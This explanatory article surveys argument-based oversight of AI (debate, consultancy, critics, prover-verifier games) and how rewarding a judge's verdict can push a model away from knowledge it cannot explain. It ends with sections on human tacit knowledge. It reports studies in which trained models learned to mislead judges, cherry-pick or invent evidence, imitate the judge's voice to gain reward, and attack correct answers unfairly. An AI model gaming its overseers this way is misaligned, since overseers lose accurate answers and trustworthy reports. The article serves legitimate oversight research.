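# Argument-based oversight of AI and the penalty on knowledge a model cannot explain

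## Judging an AI's answer by its arguments

Argument-based oversight is a family of methods for supervising artificial intelligence models on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check directly. A model gives an answer, and the same model or another one argues for it, against it, or both. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the arguments and gives a verdict, which developers use as the reward in training. In the best-known version, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*, two models argue before a human judge. Researchers have since used the idea to train large models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind by a form of debate, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge.

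All these methods favour answers that a model can defend. A model may also have knowledge that it cannot defend, and then the answer that earns the most reward can differ from the one to which the model assigns the highest probability.

### Why a supervisor would judge arguments

A person can show a model how to do some tasks, and can recognise success at others they cannot do themselves, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Irving and colleagues were concerned with harder tasks, which a person can neither demonstrate nor judge, because the answer has a flaw too subtle to notice or rests on behaviour too complicated to follow. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) list reasons why people's direct judgements fail on such questions, including bias, missing expertise and lack of time to think. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for instance,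 may take detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. They hope that a judge can follow an argument that the judge could never have come up with. They also grant that a judge might like hearing a prejudice confirmed, and would then reward debaters for confirming it.

A more practical reason is that many tasks have no automatic test of success. A single attempt by an AI agent can also run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), far more than people can review quickly enough to keep up with training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, therefore expect current models to judge the training of their successors. But convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task. Adding an opponent that attacks the answer is supposed to make it harder to convince the judge of a wrong one.

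### Debate, consultancy, critique and prover-verifier games

In a debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, the judge reads the exchange, and the model that the judge prefers wins the reward. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports beforehand. The scheme assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test by experiment. In the DeepMind version, one copy of the model solves a mathematics problem and another copy attacks the solution. The judge votes eight times, the solver's reward is the share of votes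 in its favour, and the attacker gets the rest. The developers keep only the solver's first answer for later use, so the debate matters only for its effect on the first answers the model learns to give.

In consultancy, one model argues for an answer before the judge, with no opponent. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a baseline for debate, with a consultant who had to defend the wrong answer half of the time. They meant it as a worst case of ordinary training on human ratings, where raters who cannot tell true from false reward whatever sounds true. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used an open form instead, in which the model argues for the answer it produced. A model that picks its own side can drift towards the side that is easier to argue, which assigning the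 side prevents. Outside training, a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in much the same position as the judge of a consultancy, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer and reports them to the judge. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries of texts, and people who had the critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked without them. The models learned both to answer yes or no to whether a summary had a flaw and to describe the flaw in writing, which a judge needs in order to know what is wrong. When developers reward a critic for persuading the judge, critique starts to become debate, and the attacker in the DeepMind experiment is a critic of this kind.

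In a prover-verifier game, a strong model (the prover) writes solutions that a weaker model (the verifier) must learn to tell right from wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, ran the game on school mathematics problems with known answers. The prover sometimes plays a helpful role, in which it is rewarded for correct and convincing solutions, and sometimes a sneaky role, in which it is rewarded for wrong and convincing ones. The verifier trains on both. The game succeeds if it achieves completeness, meaning that the prover can get correct answers accepted, and soundness, meaning that it cannot get wrong ones accepted. Kirchner and colleagues' definition of completeness also requires the helpful prover to always be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, drop that condition,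 since a model can fail on some problems and still write checkable solutions to others. The aim is legibility, which is how easily a reader can follow a solution and tell whether it is correct. A legible solution can be a reconstruction rather than a record of how the model found the answer, so long as a reader would catch its errors.

### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on a long series of debates in which people stood in for the models and argued about physics problems. They worked from the hypothesis that knowledge broadly comes either from reasoning step by step, as in logic or computation, or from learning from data and generalising. Adding up a restaurant bill is an example of the first, and recognising a friend's walk from across the street is an example of the second.

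Debate suits the first way because such reasoning can be divided into steps. If one debater's argument has a false step, the other can point it out. The debaters then break that step into smaller ones and repeat the process until they disagree about something the judge can settle. The judge never sees most of the argument, but if an opponent with a strong incentive to find a false step hasn't found one, that is some evidence that the unseen parts are sound.

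A generalisation from data has no such steps for an opponent to attack. In an interview with Daniel Filan (2021) on the podcast AXRP, Barnes described a model whose only argument is that "this heuristic worked on all the training data I've seen". To check the claim, the judge would have to go back through the data. In principle, a debate could do this piecemeal. The model would state how well the heuristic did on each half of the data, the opponent would challenge one of the two figures, and they would keep halving the data until they reached a single example. Barnes thinks this is hopeless in practice because an efficient learner keeps the heuristic but discards the record of how it performed on each example, so neither debater would have the figures.

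The two kinds of knowledge are not cleanly separated. Barnes and Christiano find it plausible that a substantial share of what a model knows can be supported by arguments a person could follow at every step, even where the model itself took a shortcut. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, suspect that AI's advantage over people lies less in computation than in facts it has learned about the world. They argue that no physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of the problems that computer scientists class as intractable. A system that seems to solve such problems, as AlphaFold does with the shapes of proteins, has probably learned which cases nature tends to produce. If they are right, much of what a supervisor would most like to get out of a model is knowledge of the second kind. But their argument rests on plausibility, and it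 leaves open how much of this learned knowledge could also be supported step by step.

### Three reasons for a missing argument

A model may have the right answer but offer no argument that the judge can check. There may be no argument in human terms. The pattern behind the answer might involve features that nobody has named, and the only evidence for it might be that it has held up so far. Irving and colleagues foresaw a version of this problem, in which an argument depends on concepts or methods of reasoning that the judge lacks. The debater would first have to convince the judge that the method is sound, which might be impossible.

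An argument may also exist but be too long to check. Barnes and Christiano mapped out honest arguments for their physics problems, and two of these already had around 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim for the honest side to come out ahead. A dishonest debater can also exploit length by making an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with an error that neither side can locate.

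In other cases, a good, short argument exists but the model cannot produce it, because it learned from outcomes and never had to connect them with reasons. A specialist or a different model could supply those reasons.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Practice at explaining might help a model that has missed an argument within its reach, and giving the judge more time might help when the argument is too long. Neither helps when no argument exists. In all three cases the judge sees an answer with little support, which is also how a mistake looks. "Inarticulate knowledge" covers the three cases but not the mistake. It means a belief that is reliably accurate but for which the model cannot produce an argument the judge can check. The older term for this in people is tacit knowledge. Barnes and Christiano believe it is common among human experts. They think experts are justified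 in being 90% confident far more often than they could write out, in reasonable time, an argument a layperson could verify. This is their considered impression, and they did not measure it.

### Estimating what a model believes

To find out whether training has moved a model away from its belief, researchers need to estimate that belief. Here, a model's belief means the probability it gives to an answer when nothing depends on defending that answer. Researchers cannot measure this probability directly, and each of the usual substitutes has a weakness.

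The easiest way to measure a model's belief is to use its output probability. Saunders and colleagues asked a model whether a summary had a flaw, then divided the probability of the word "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". Strictly, this is the probability of a word in a context, and *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) concedes that whether it amounts to belief is philosophically contentious. One can also ask the model to state a probability. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) inferred a belief from many different responses and then tested how much of its predictive power a single stated probability could recover. It recovered over 90% for the best models and considerably less for weak ones. Stated judgements can also shift with the wording of the question and the conversation before it, which is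 one reason why *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) preferred to look inside the model.

Another approach is to ask a model the same question many times and count its answers. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this self-consistency method estimates confidence from how stable the outputs are. But stability can mislead when answers are judged by their arguments, since a model that has learned to give the defensible answer may give it every time.

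The remaining option is to examine the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an output. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from these whether a statement is true. Activations may contain information that outputs don't reveal. *Inside-Out* (2025) found that internal scoring ranked answers more accurately than any measure based on outputs in all three models examined, by an average relative gap of 40%. However, probes transfer poorly. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes generally failed on tasks other than the one they were trained on. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on other kinds of truth failed to detect sycophantic lying, where a model tells users what they want to hear, and transfer was worse in chat models than in the base models they were built from.

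*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a probe fitted only on contexts where the model complies with its instructions cannot distinguish the truth from the answer the instructions prescribe. Similarly, a probe fitted after training on arguments might detect the rewarded answer instead of the model's belief. It therefore seems wiser to estimate the belief before such training begins, and by more than one method. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimated beliefs from both probes and direct questions and analysed the two sets of estimates separately, which at least makes disagreements between them visible.

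### A diagnosis without reasons

Suppose a hospital trains a model on a large archive of case records, each with the diagnosis that later proved correct. For a new patient, the model gives diagnosis A a higher probability than diagnosis B but cannot explain why. The only reasons it can give for A would apply to many other patients. It can make a much stronger case for B by listing the patient's signs that match those in a standard textbook. The judge is a doctor who has the patient's file and the textbook but has never seen the archive and must decide before the outcome is known.

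Suppose also that the model's lean towards A is well founded, so that A is right more often than B among patients like this one. Otherwise, switching to B might be an improvement, and the doctor would be right to insist on reasons. The case for B also involves no trickery, since every statement in it can be true, including the claim that these signs usually mean B, even though A is still the more likely diagnosis for this patient.

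The argument could be missing for any of the three reasons. The archive might contain an informative combination of test results that medicine has no concept for. Making the case for A might require comparing thousands of records. Or a journal article might already explain the link, and the model has failed to make the connection.

Irving and colleagues acknowledged that training for debate might reduce a model's performance. They replied, in part, that "we may not want answers that cannot be explained", since a stronger model without such a safeguard may be less trustworthy. Many doctors would agree, and would prefer diagnosis B with reasons to diagnosis A without them, but they can make that choice only if they see both. If the reward has taught the model during training to answer B, the doctor may never learn that A was more likely. The question is therefore under what conditions rewarding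 arguments makes such a model answer B.

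## How rewarding arguments changes the answer a model gives

Whether training pushes the hospital's model towards diagnosis B depends on what the model believes and on how often the judge accepts each answer. Let p(a) be the model's belief in answer a, t(a) the chance that the judge accepts the answer if it is true, and f(a) the chance that the judge accepts it if it is false. The expected reward for offering the answer is then:

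R(a) = p(a) × t(a) + (1 − p(a)) × f(a)

A reward for correctness is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. Its expected value is p(a), so the model maximizes it by giving the answer it thinks most likely to be true. A reward for the judge's verdict favors the same answer if t and f are the same for every answer and the judge accepts true answers more often than false ones. It can favor a different answer when one answer has a better argument than another.

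The model does not have to calculate any of this, because reinforcement learning makes a response more frequent if it earns more reward than the alternatives the model tried. Over many patients, the model shifts towards the kind of answer that is rewarded more. The formula assumes that the model's beliefs are well calibrated, so that, for example, A is right for about 70% of the patients for whom the model gives A a probability of 0.7.

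### The two diagnoses in numbers

A model can get more reward for an answer it thinks is probably false than for the one it believes. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3. It can say little in support of A, so the doctor accepts A only 40% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. The textbook supports B, so the doctor accepts B 80% of the time when it is true and 50% when it is false. The expected reward is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.37 for A and 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.50 = 0.59 for B, so training will favour B. The difference of 0.22 is the articulation penalty, the reward a model loses by giving the answer it believes when another answer is easier to justify.

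Even if the model were certain of A, it would earn only 0.40 for saying so, and it could earn 0.50 by arguing for a diagnosis it knew to be false. The reward depends on the doctor's verdict, which for A hardly depends on whether A is true.

Also rewarding correctness can fix this. If a share λ of the reward is for correctness and the rest is for the verdict, A earns 0.37 + 0.33λ and B earns 0.59 − 0.29λ, so A earns more once λ exceeds about 0.355. Prover-verifier training also makes the reward depend partly on correctness. But someone has to know the right answers, and as Kenton and colleagues point out, a developer who has them can train on them directly and does not need a judge. The hospital knows how its old cases turned out but not its new ones. It could reward correctness on the old cases, though the model might then learn to follow its beliefs on cases of that kind and its arguments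 everywhere else.

### Training on approval alone

Developers already train chatbots partly on people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This amounts to the reward above with no opponent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how such training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. Because people are too slow to rate every output during training, the reward for the reading answers came from models that predicted human ratings, and the reward for the programs depended on whether the code passed the two easiest tests. Afterwards, 35 people judged the reading answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten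 minutes for each.

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People's acceptance of wrong reading answers rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with the other. Their acceptance of wrong programs rose from 30% to 48%. The reading model had become better at inventing or cherry-picking evidence and at keeping its arguments consistent. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, accuracy improved, but the arguments on the reading task remained unconvincing and often left people unsure, because rewarding only the answer does not train a model to argue for it.

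The reading experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the code cut each story off so early that 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the story. Neither the model nor its judge could therefore tell which answer was right, and training could reward little except a plausible argument. When both had the full story and a newer model was used, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three settings, and did so without the human judges.

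*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say that cutting texts short is common in practice, and that withholding the story imitates people who have no time to check a long document. That fairly describes some judges. But without the story, judges in the reading experiment could not check anything, so its figures are a poor guide to training on human approval in general.

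Later experiments support the broader worry. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses. In a marketplace test, the same training increased both unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues also trained a model against the judge alone. Its accuracy on new mathematics problems peaked at about 73% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. Late in training, almost every solution contained remarks written to look like the judge's or the critic's, and the judge's written reasoning had shrunk from 3,000 words to 500.

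Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of N optimization* approximated training with less compute by generating 50 answers to each question and selecting those the judge preferred. On coding tasks, stronger selection led the judge to accept more answers but made the selected answers less accurate. On a set of abstract puzzles, however, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. Rewarding a model for convincing a judge does no harm when the judge favors correct answers reliably enough.

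Wen, Kenton and their colleagues measured answers and verdicts, not beliefs. The result closest to a switch from A to B is DeepMind's, where the model got more mathematics problems wrong than it had earlier in training. But a model can normally write down an argument for a correct answer to a mathematics problem. The decline therefore shows that a model can learn to persuade while becoming less accurate, but it doesn't show what happens to knowledge that the model could never support with an argument.

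### What an opponent changes

Now suppose an opponent attacks whatever the model proposes, so the doctor accepts a false B only 10% of the time. The other figures stay the same.

| Answer | Belief | Accepted if true | Accepted if false | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| B, without an opponent | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| B, with an opponent | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

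A now wins, although it is no easier to explain than before. An articulation penalty therefore requires both a missing argument for one answer and a rival answer whose argument survives attack even when that rival is false. In this example, A wins only if the opponent gets a false B accepted less than about 19% of the time. Some of the bias remains even at 10%, because the model will answer A only when its belief in A exceeds 0.625, so at 0.6 it would still answer B.

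Adding an opponent, or critic, has helped in practice. With a critic, the DeepMind model's accuracy peaked at about 75% and stayed near that level. In Arcadia Alignment's coding tasks, a critic eliminated the loss of accuracy. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In three of them, a critic reduced the judge's acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

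Cutting the acceptance of a false B by ten points, from 50% to 40%, would still leave B ahead of diagnosis A by 0.52 to 0.37. The starting figures are invented, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale. Whatever the figures, there is reason to doubt that the cut would carry over to diagnosis. Elasky and colleagues used programming and logic tasks, where a critic can show that an answer is wrong by giving an input on which the program fails. Every statement in the case for B is true, so a critic has no such error to point to. The opponent is usually a copy of the same model, which favours A because of the same archive and can offer no more support for A than the first copy can. It can object that the textbook pattern does not hold for patients like this one, but it cannot show why.

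The assumption that A's own figures stay the same is also doubtful. *Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* describes a training run on competition mathematics in which the critic was rewarded for getting proposals rejected. The critic learned to condemn every proposal in harsh language. In the longer version of the game, it agreed with a solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when no reply was possible. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, yet the proposed solutions kept getting more accurate.

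The formula shows how this can happen. An attack that lowers the acceptance of every answer by the same amount does not change which answer is best to give. But an answer without an argument probably has less protection against a harsh and unfounded attack than one supported by a textbook. If the doctor's acceptance of A when A is true fell from 40% to 30% and B's figures did not change, A would earn 0.30, slightly less than B's 0.31.

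### Who chooses the side

So far the model has chosen which diagnosis to defend, but the hospital could assign it a side instead. In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates between people in which one debater defended the correct answer and the other a clearly worse one. Their target was for judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. If the hospital assigned sides in this way, the doctor might still wrongly prefer B. But the reward would teach the model to argue better for whichever side it received, and would not directly teach it to offer B, because the model would not have chosen its answer. The hospital could still ask the model, outside the debate, which diagnosis it considered more likely.

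When debaters must defend different answers, one of them earns its reward by defending a worse answer. Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid training models to do that, so their proposal lets both debaters choose their answers, including the same one. They hoped that at equilibrium, when neither debater can gain by changing strategy, both would tell the truth as convincingly as they could. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) provides some evidence for this, finding that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they believed.

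Because debaters choose their answers freely, the reward also determines which answer they give. Two equally skilled debaters who give the same answer will each win half the time, so A is worth choosing only if it would beat B in more than half of their debates. Otherwise, both debaters do best by answering B, and the doctor reads a debate that never mentions A.

In open consultancy, a model chooses which answer to argue for and faces no opponent. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) compared this with consultancy in which the experimenters assign the answer. When the consultant argued for a correct answer, the judge did about equally well in both. When the consultant argued for a wrong answer, the judge did worse if the consultant had chosen it. A likely reason is that a model's own mistakes are plausible, whereas an assigned wrong answer may be hard to defend.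 Judges also caught far more of these self-chosen errors when an opponent was present.

Many experiments comparing debate with consultancy assigned participants the answer they had to defend. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites several in which judges were less accurate under consultancy, and notes that human consultants often caused mistakes by obscuring the relevant evidence. Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not endorse makes consultancy look weaker than it is, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) mentions similar criticism of the baseline. Assigned consultancy also has a drawback for studying the articulation penalty, because the consultant never picks an answer and the experiment cannot show whether the reward would have changed its choice.

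Consultancy may also become riskier as models become more capable. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, agents proposed what an image showed and revealed small parts of it to a judge. With the same judge, consultancy became less accurate as the agent grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed level. But debate did little better than pooling the judge's verdicts on randomly chosen parts of the image, so the opponent seems to have limited the loss of accuracy without contributing much else.

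### Short debates and long arguments

Judges have limited time, so debates have to be short. An early objection to Irving and colleagues' proposal was that limits on length would favour answers with short arguments. Suppose two models each write a program and debate which is better. Explaining a good design may take pages, but a single figure is enough to show that a program is fast. Under a tight limit, the models would do better by writing fast programs than well-designed ones.

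One could also describe this more favourably as a preference for answers the judge can be confident about. That description seems right if a model without a short argument gives a vaguer answer or says it does not know, but wrong if the model gives a different definite answer, as it does with diagnosis B. In the formula, a limit on argument length lowers t for a true answer that needs a long defence and raises f for a false answer whose flaw needs a long explanation.

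The penalty on knowledge a model cannot explain is especially likely to affect conclusions drawn from large amounts of data. A debate needs about 20 steps to settle a claim about a million patient records by repeated halving, and Irving and colleagues note that the debaters also need to describe each subset in a way the judge understands.

Arguments built from many weak clues have a related problem, because a debater can win by refuting one clue and ignoring the others. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each clue, so that an opponent can attack a weak one only if the other side has overstated it. They add that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge. Also, even a debater whose confidence is right on average will overstate some clues, and the opponent can look for those.

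Barnes and colleagues limited debaters to 250 characters for a claim and the two to four smaller claims supporting it. Debaters struggled to refer precisely to unfamiliar concepts in so little space, and dishonest debaters took advantage by reinterpreting what they had said. The group also avoided questions that debaters could answer only from observation. One had been about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a toy spring. Videos showed what it did, but nobody on the project could find a convincing explanation of why. Barnes and colleagues did not expect or require debate to work on such questions, so the hospital's diagnosis A would have been out of scope.

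When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, the critic's attacks grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words on critiques and rebuttals restored the balance, but they also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Adding a rebuttal has had mixed results. It helped when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge, but not when the judge was at its normal strength. Arcadia Alignment found that a rebuttal raised accuracy on the coding tasks and the puzzles but lowered it on formal mathematical proofs.

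### Stating a probability instead of an argument

The model might say that it is 70% sure of A and cannot explain why. If the doctor gives weight to such a statement, t and f both rise for A, and in the version without an opponent, an increase of more than 0.22 in each would make A the better answer. But the model can say the same about B without penalty. Wen and colleagues list assertiveness among the things that lead people to approve flawed answers. If a higher stated probability always makes acceptance more likely, the model does best by stating 100%, whatever it believes.

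Irving and colleagues would also have the judge reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided the debater can show that the ignorance is justified. Without that condition, debaters could plead ignorance on every question. But the hospital's model would still struggle to meet it, because the opponent can point to the signs of B in the patient's file and the model would have to explain why they are not conclusive.

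A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a model's expected score is highest when it states the probability it believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, which deducts the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the answer is true and 0 if it is false. For a belief p and a stated probability q, the expected deduction is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. If the belief is 0.7, the expected deduction is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.30 for stating 1 and 0.25 for stating 0.5.

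Rewarding people or models more for being right is not enough to get this result. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues paid their human judges $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for an incorrect one, and $2 for answering "unsure". A judge who thought their verdict had a 50% chance of being right would therefore earn $5 on average by claiming to be certain, but only $2 by being honest. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage people from answering "unsure". They say that the scheme is not a proper scoring rule and that nobody should read the stated confidence as a true probability.

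A proper scoring rule makes it best for a model to state its true belief only if the stated probability has no other effect on the reward. Suppose the hospital subtracts the Brier deduction from the reward for winning, and raising the stated probability from 0 to 1 would add 0.2 to the chance of winning. A model with a belief of 0.7 would then do best by stating 0.8.

The rule also needs the true outcome. The hospital has it for past patients, and a record of the model's forecasts for them could give the doctor a reason to trust a probability stated without an argument. For a new patient, the only result available during the debate is the doctor's verdict. If the hospital uses that verdict in place of the outcome, the model does best by predicting the verdict. In the example without an opponent, it would state 0.37 for A and 0.59 for B.

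## What people know but cannot explain

The hospital's model has a human counterpart in tacit knowledge, a term from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) writes that he can say he knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot tell how he keeps his balance. He later wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", a line that *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* traces to his book *The Tacit Dimension*. Besides physical skills, he had in mind the hunches and informed guesses that scientists work from, which may aim at the truth even though no one could write them down as statements.

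The sociologist Harry Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what stops people from putting it into words. In Chicago Reference's summary of his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what bodies can do but people cannot describe, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living in it. Cycling through a city's traffic takes this kind of knowledge, because the rider has to sense what local drivers will tolerate.

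Collins thinks people could in principle put relational and somatic knowledge into words. A physicist can write down the mechanics of balance, for example, though this won't help anyone learn to ride a bicycle. Collins knows of no way to put collective knowledge into words. Relational knowledge is the most hopeful case for a judge, because an argument exists and a good interviewer might draw it out. Collective knowledge may cause less trouble than Collins's division suggests, because a judge from the same society shares it and may accept a claim without hearing an argument.

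### Skills without rules

In the late 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber asked people to memorise strings of consonants. They did not know that a set of rules, an artificial grammar, determined which letters could follow which. According to *Influence of Emotions on Elementary-School Children's Implicit Learning*, they then found new strings easier to memorise if the strings followed the rules, and could say which new strings were grammatical, although they did not know the rules explicitly. *Implicit Learning, Bilingualism, and Dyslexia* reports that other researchers have replicated this result many times. In one later experiment, quoted in *Unconscious knowledge*, people classified 65% of strings correctly when they said they were guessing, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right. That experiment had only ten participants, so the figure is rough.

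Psychologists disagree about what people learn in this task. *Does complexity matter?* lists three accounts: people pick up probabilities, remember examples, or abstract the rules. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that memory for whole strings, or small rules about parts of them, often explains the results better than hidden knowledge of the grammar. If so, people can't state the grammar because they aren't using it. This is a good objection to the claim that people have unconscious knowledge of rules, but it does little to help the judge check their answers. Someone who classifies strings by their likeness to earlier ones can truthfully say "it looks like the ones I saw", but a judge who never saw those strings cannot check this. Barnes's model had the same problem, because its only argument was that a heuristic had worked on its training data.

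Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people learning to control a simulated system. In their best-known task, people ran a sugar factory, choosing the number of workers in each period to keep output at a target. In suitable units, output was twice the number of workers minus the previous period's output, plus a small random error, so the same workforce could produce very different results from one period to the next. With practice, people got better at running the factory but no better at answering written questions about how it worked. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control of the factory, unless they also had to talk through what they were doing as they did it.

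Berry and Broadbent also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer the questions worse, which looked like evidence for two separate ways of learning. *Negative correlations between control performance and verbalizable knowledge* (Buchner, Funke and Berry, 1995) offers a more ordinary explanation. Good controllers keep the factory near its target, so they see fewer of the situations the questions ask about than bad controllers do. The paper's experiments supported this explanation, within limits. The negative correlation is therefore little evidence about whether skill and explanation compete. The finding that practice improved control without improving the answers is easier to defend, though a questionnaire can always miss something a person knows.

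### Describing a face

These experiments show that people know things they fail to put into words, but not that trying to do so causes harm. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) reported such harm in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*. They showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a detailed description of the robber while others did an unrelated writing task, and then everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs. Those who had described him identified him less often.

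Later studies found mixed and usually smaller effects, so Alogna, Attaya and colleagues repeated two of the experiments in many laboratories for *Registered replication report* (2014). All the laboratories registered their plans in advance. By mistake, the first round had people write the description straight after the video and then do a 20-minute crossword before the lineup. The second round put the crossword before the description, as Schooler and Engstler-Schooler had done in their main experiment.

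| When people described the robber | Original change in correct identifications | Change in the replication | Laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the video | −22 points | −4 points | 31 |
| 20 minutes later, just before the lineup | −25 points | −16 points | 22 |

The 95% confidence interval for the larger effect ran from 12 to 20 points, and all 22 laboratories found an effect in the same direction. The finding is about as solid as any in this area, but describing the robber may not have damaged people's memory. The robber was in every lineup, so anyone who became more reluctant to choose a face would also have made fewer correct identifications. People who had written a description did answer "not present" more often when they were wrong.

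Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes added lineups without the robber to separate memory from caution (*The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*). Writing the description 20 minutes after the video reduced people's ability to tell guilty from innocent faces, but writing it straight after did not affect that ability. The later descriptions also contained fewer features that set the robber apart and more that would fit anyone in the lineup. Holdstock, Dalton and colleagues recruited about 2,000 people and used the delayed version (*Lineup identification in young and older witnesses*, 2022). They again found fewer correct identifications, but they attributed the drop to caution, with no loss in the ability to tell faces apart.

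The two studies disagree. Holdstock and colleagues' study is larger, and its methods were reviewed before the data were collected. If Holdstock and colleagues are right, people still recognised the robber about as well after describing him but were less willing to say so. Someone who saw only their answers could easily mistake this for forgetting. The same mistake is possible with a model, whose answers may change in training while its belief stays the same.

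### Reasons for liking a jam

Giving reasons can also change what people say they prefer. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 students taste and rate strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half gave reasons for their choice of university subject. The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated at 0.55 with those of trained tasters, compared with only 0.11 for students who had, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Students who analysed their reasons and students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than a control group did.

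Wilson and Schooler propose that giving reasons draws people's attention to whatever is easy to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, even if it had little to do with why they liked the jam. People then rate the jam by those reasons. This resembles the articulation penalty, except that no judge or reward pushes people toward the answer they can explain.

The jam study is weaker than its fame suggests. It was small, and most participants gave their reasons only after tasting all five jams, so they may have confused one with another. The MIT Press Reader cites a footnote in the original paper reporting that five people who gave reasons after each jam agreed more closely with the experts. An expert's opinion may also be the wrong standard for what a student should enjoy. A study by Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) partly avoids this last objection by measuring people's own later satisfaction.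 Students who had to give reasons before choosing a free poster chose differently from other students and were less happy with their posters a few weeks later.

There is only weak evidence for the broader claim that people make complex decisions better when they don't think about them. In an early experiment, 60% of people who solved anagrams before choosing picked the best of four imaginary cars, compared with 25% of those who spent that time thinking about the choice. Many researchers failed to replicate this result. In a later experiment with almost 400 people, about 60% chose the best option whether or not they had time to deliberate. So the evidence doesn't favour intuition in general, and how much giving reasons harms people's judgment probably depends on how well the available words fit what they are judging.

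### Choosing what one can defend

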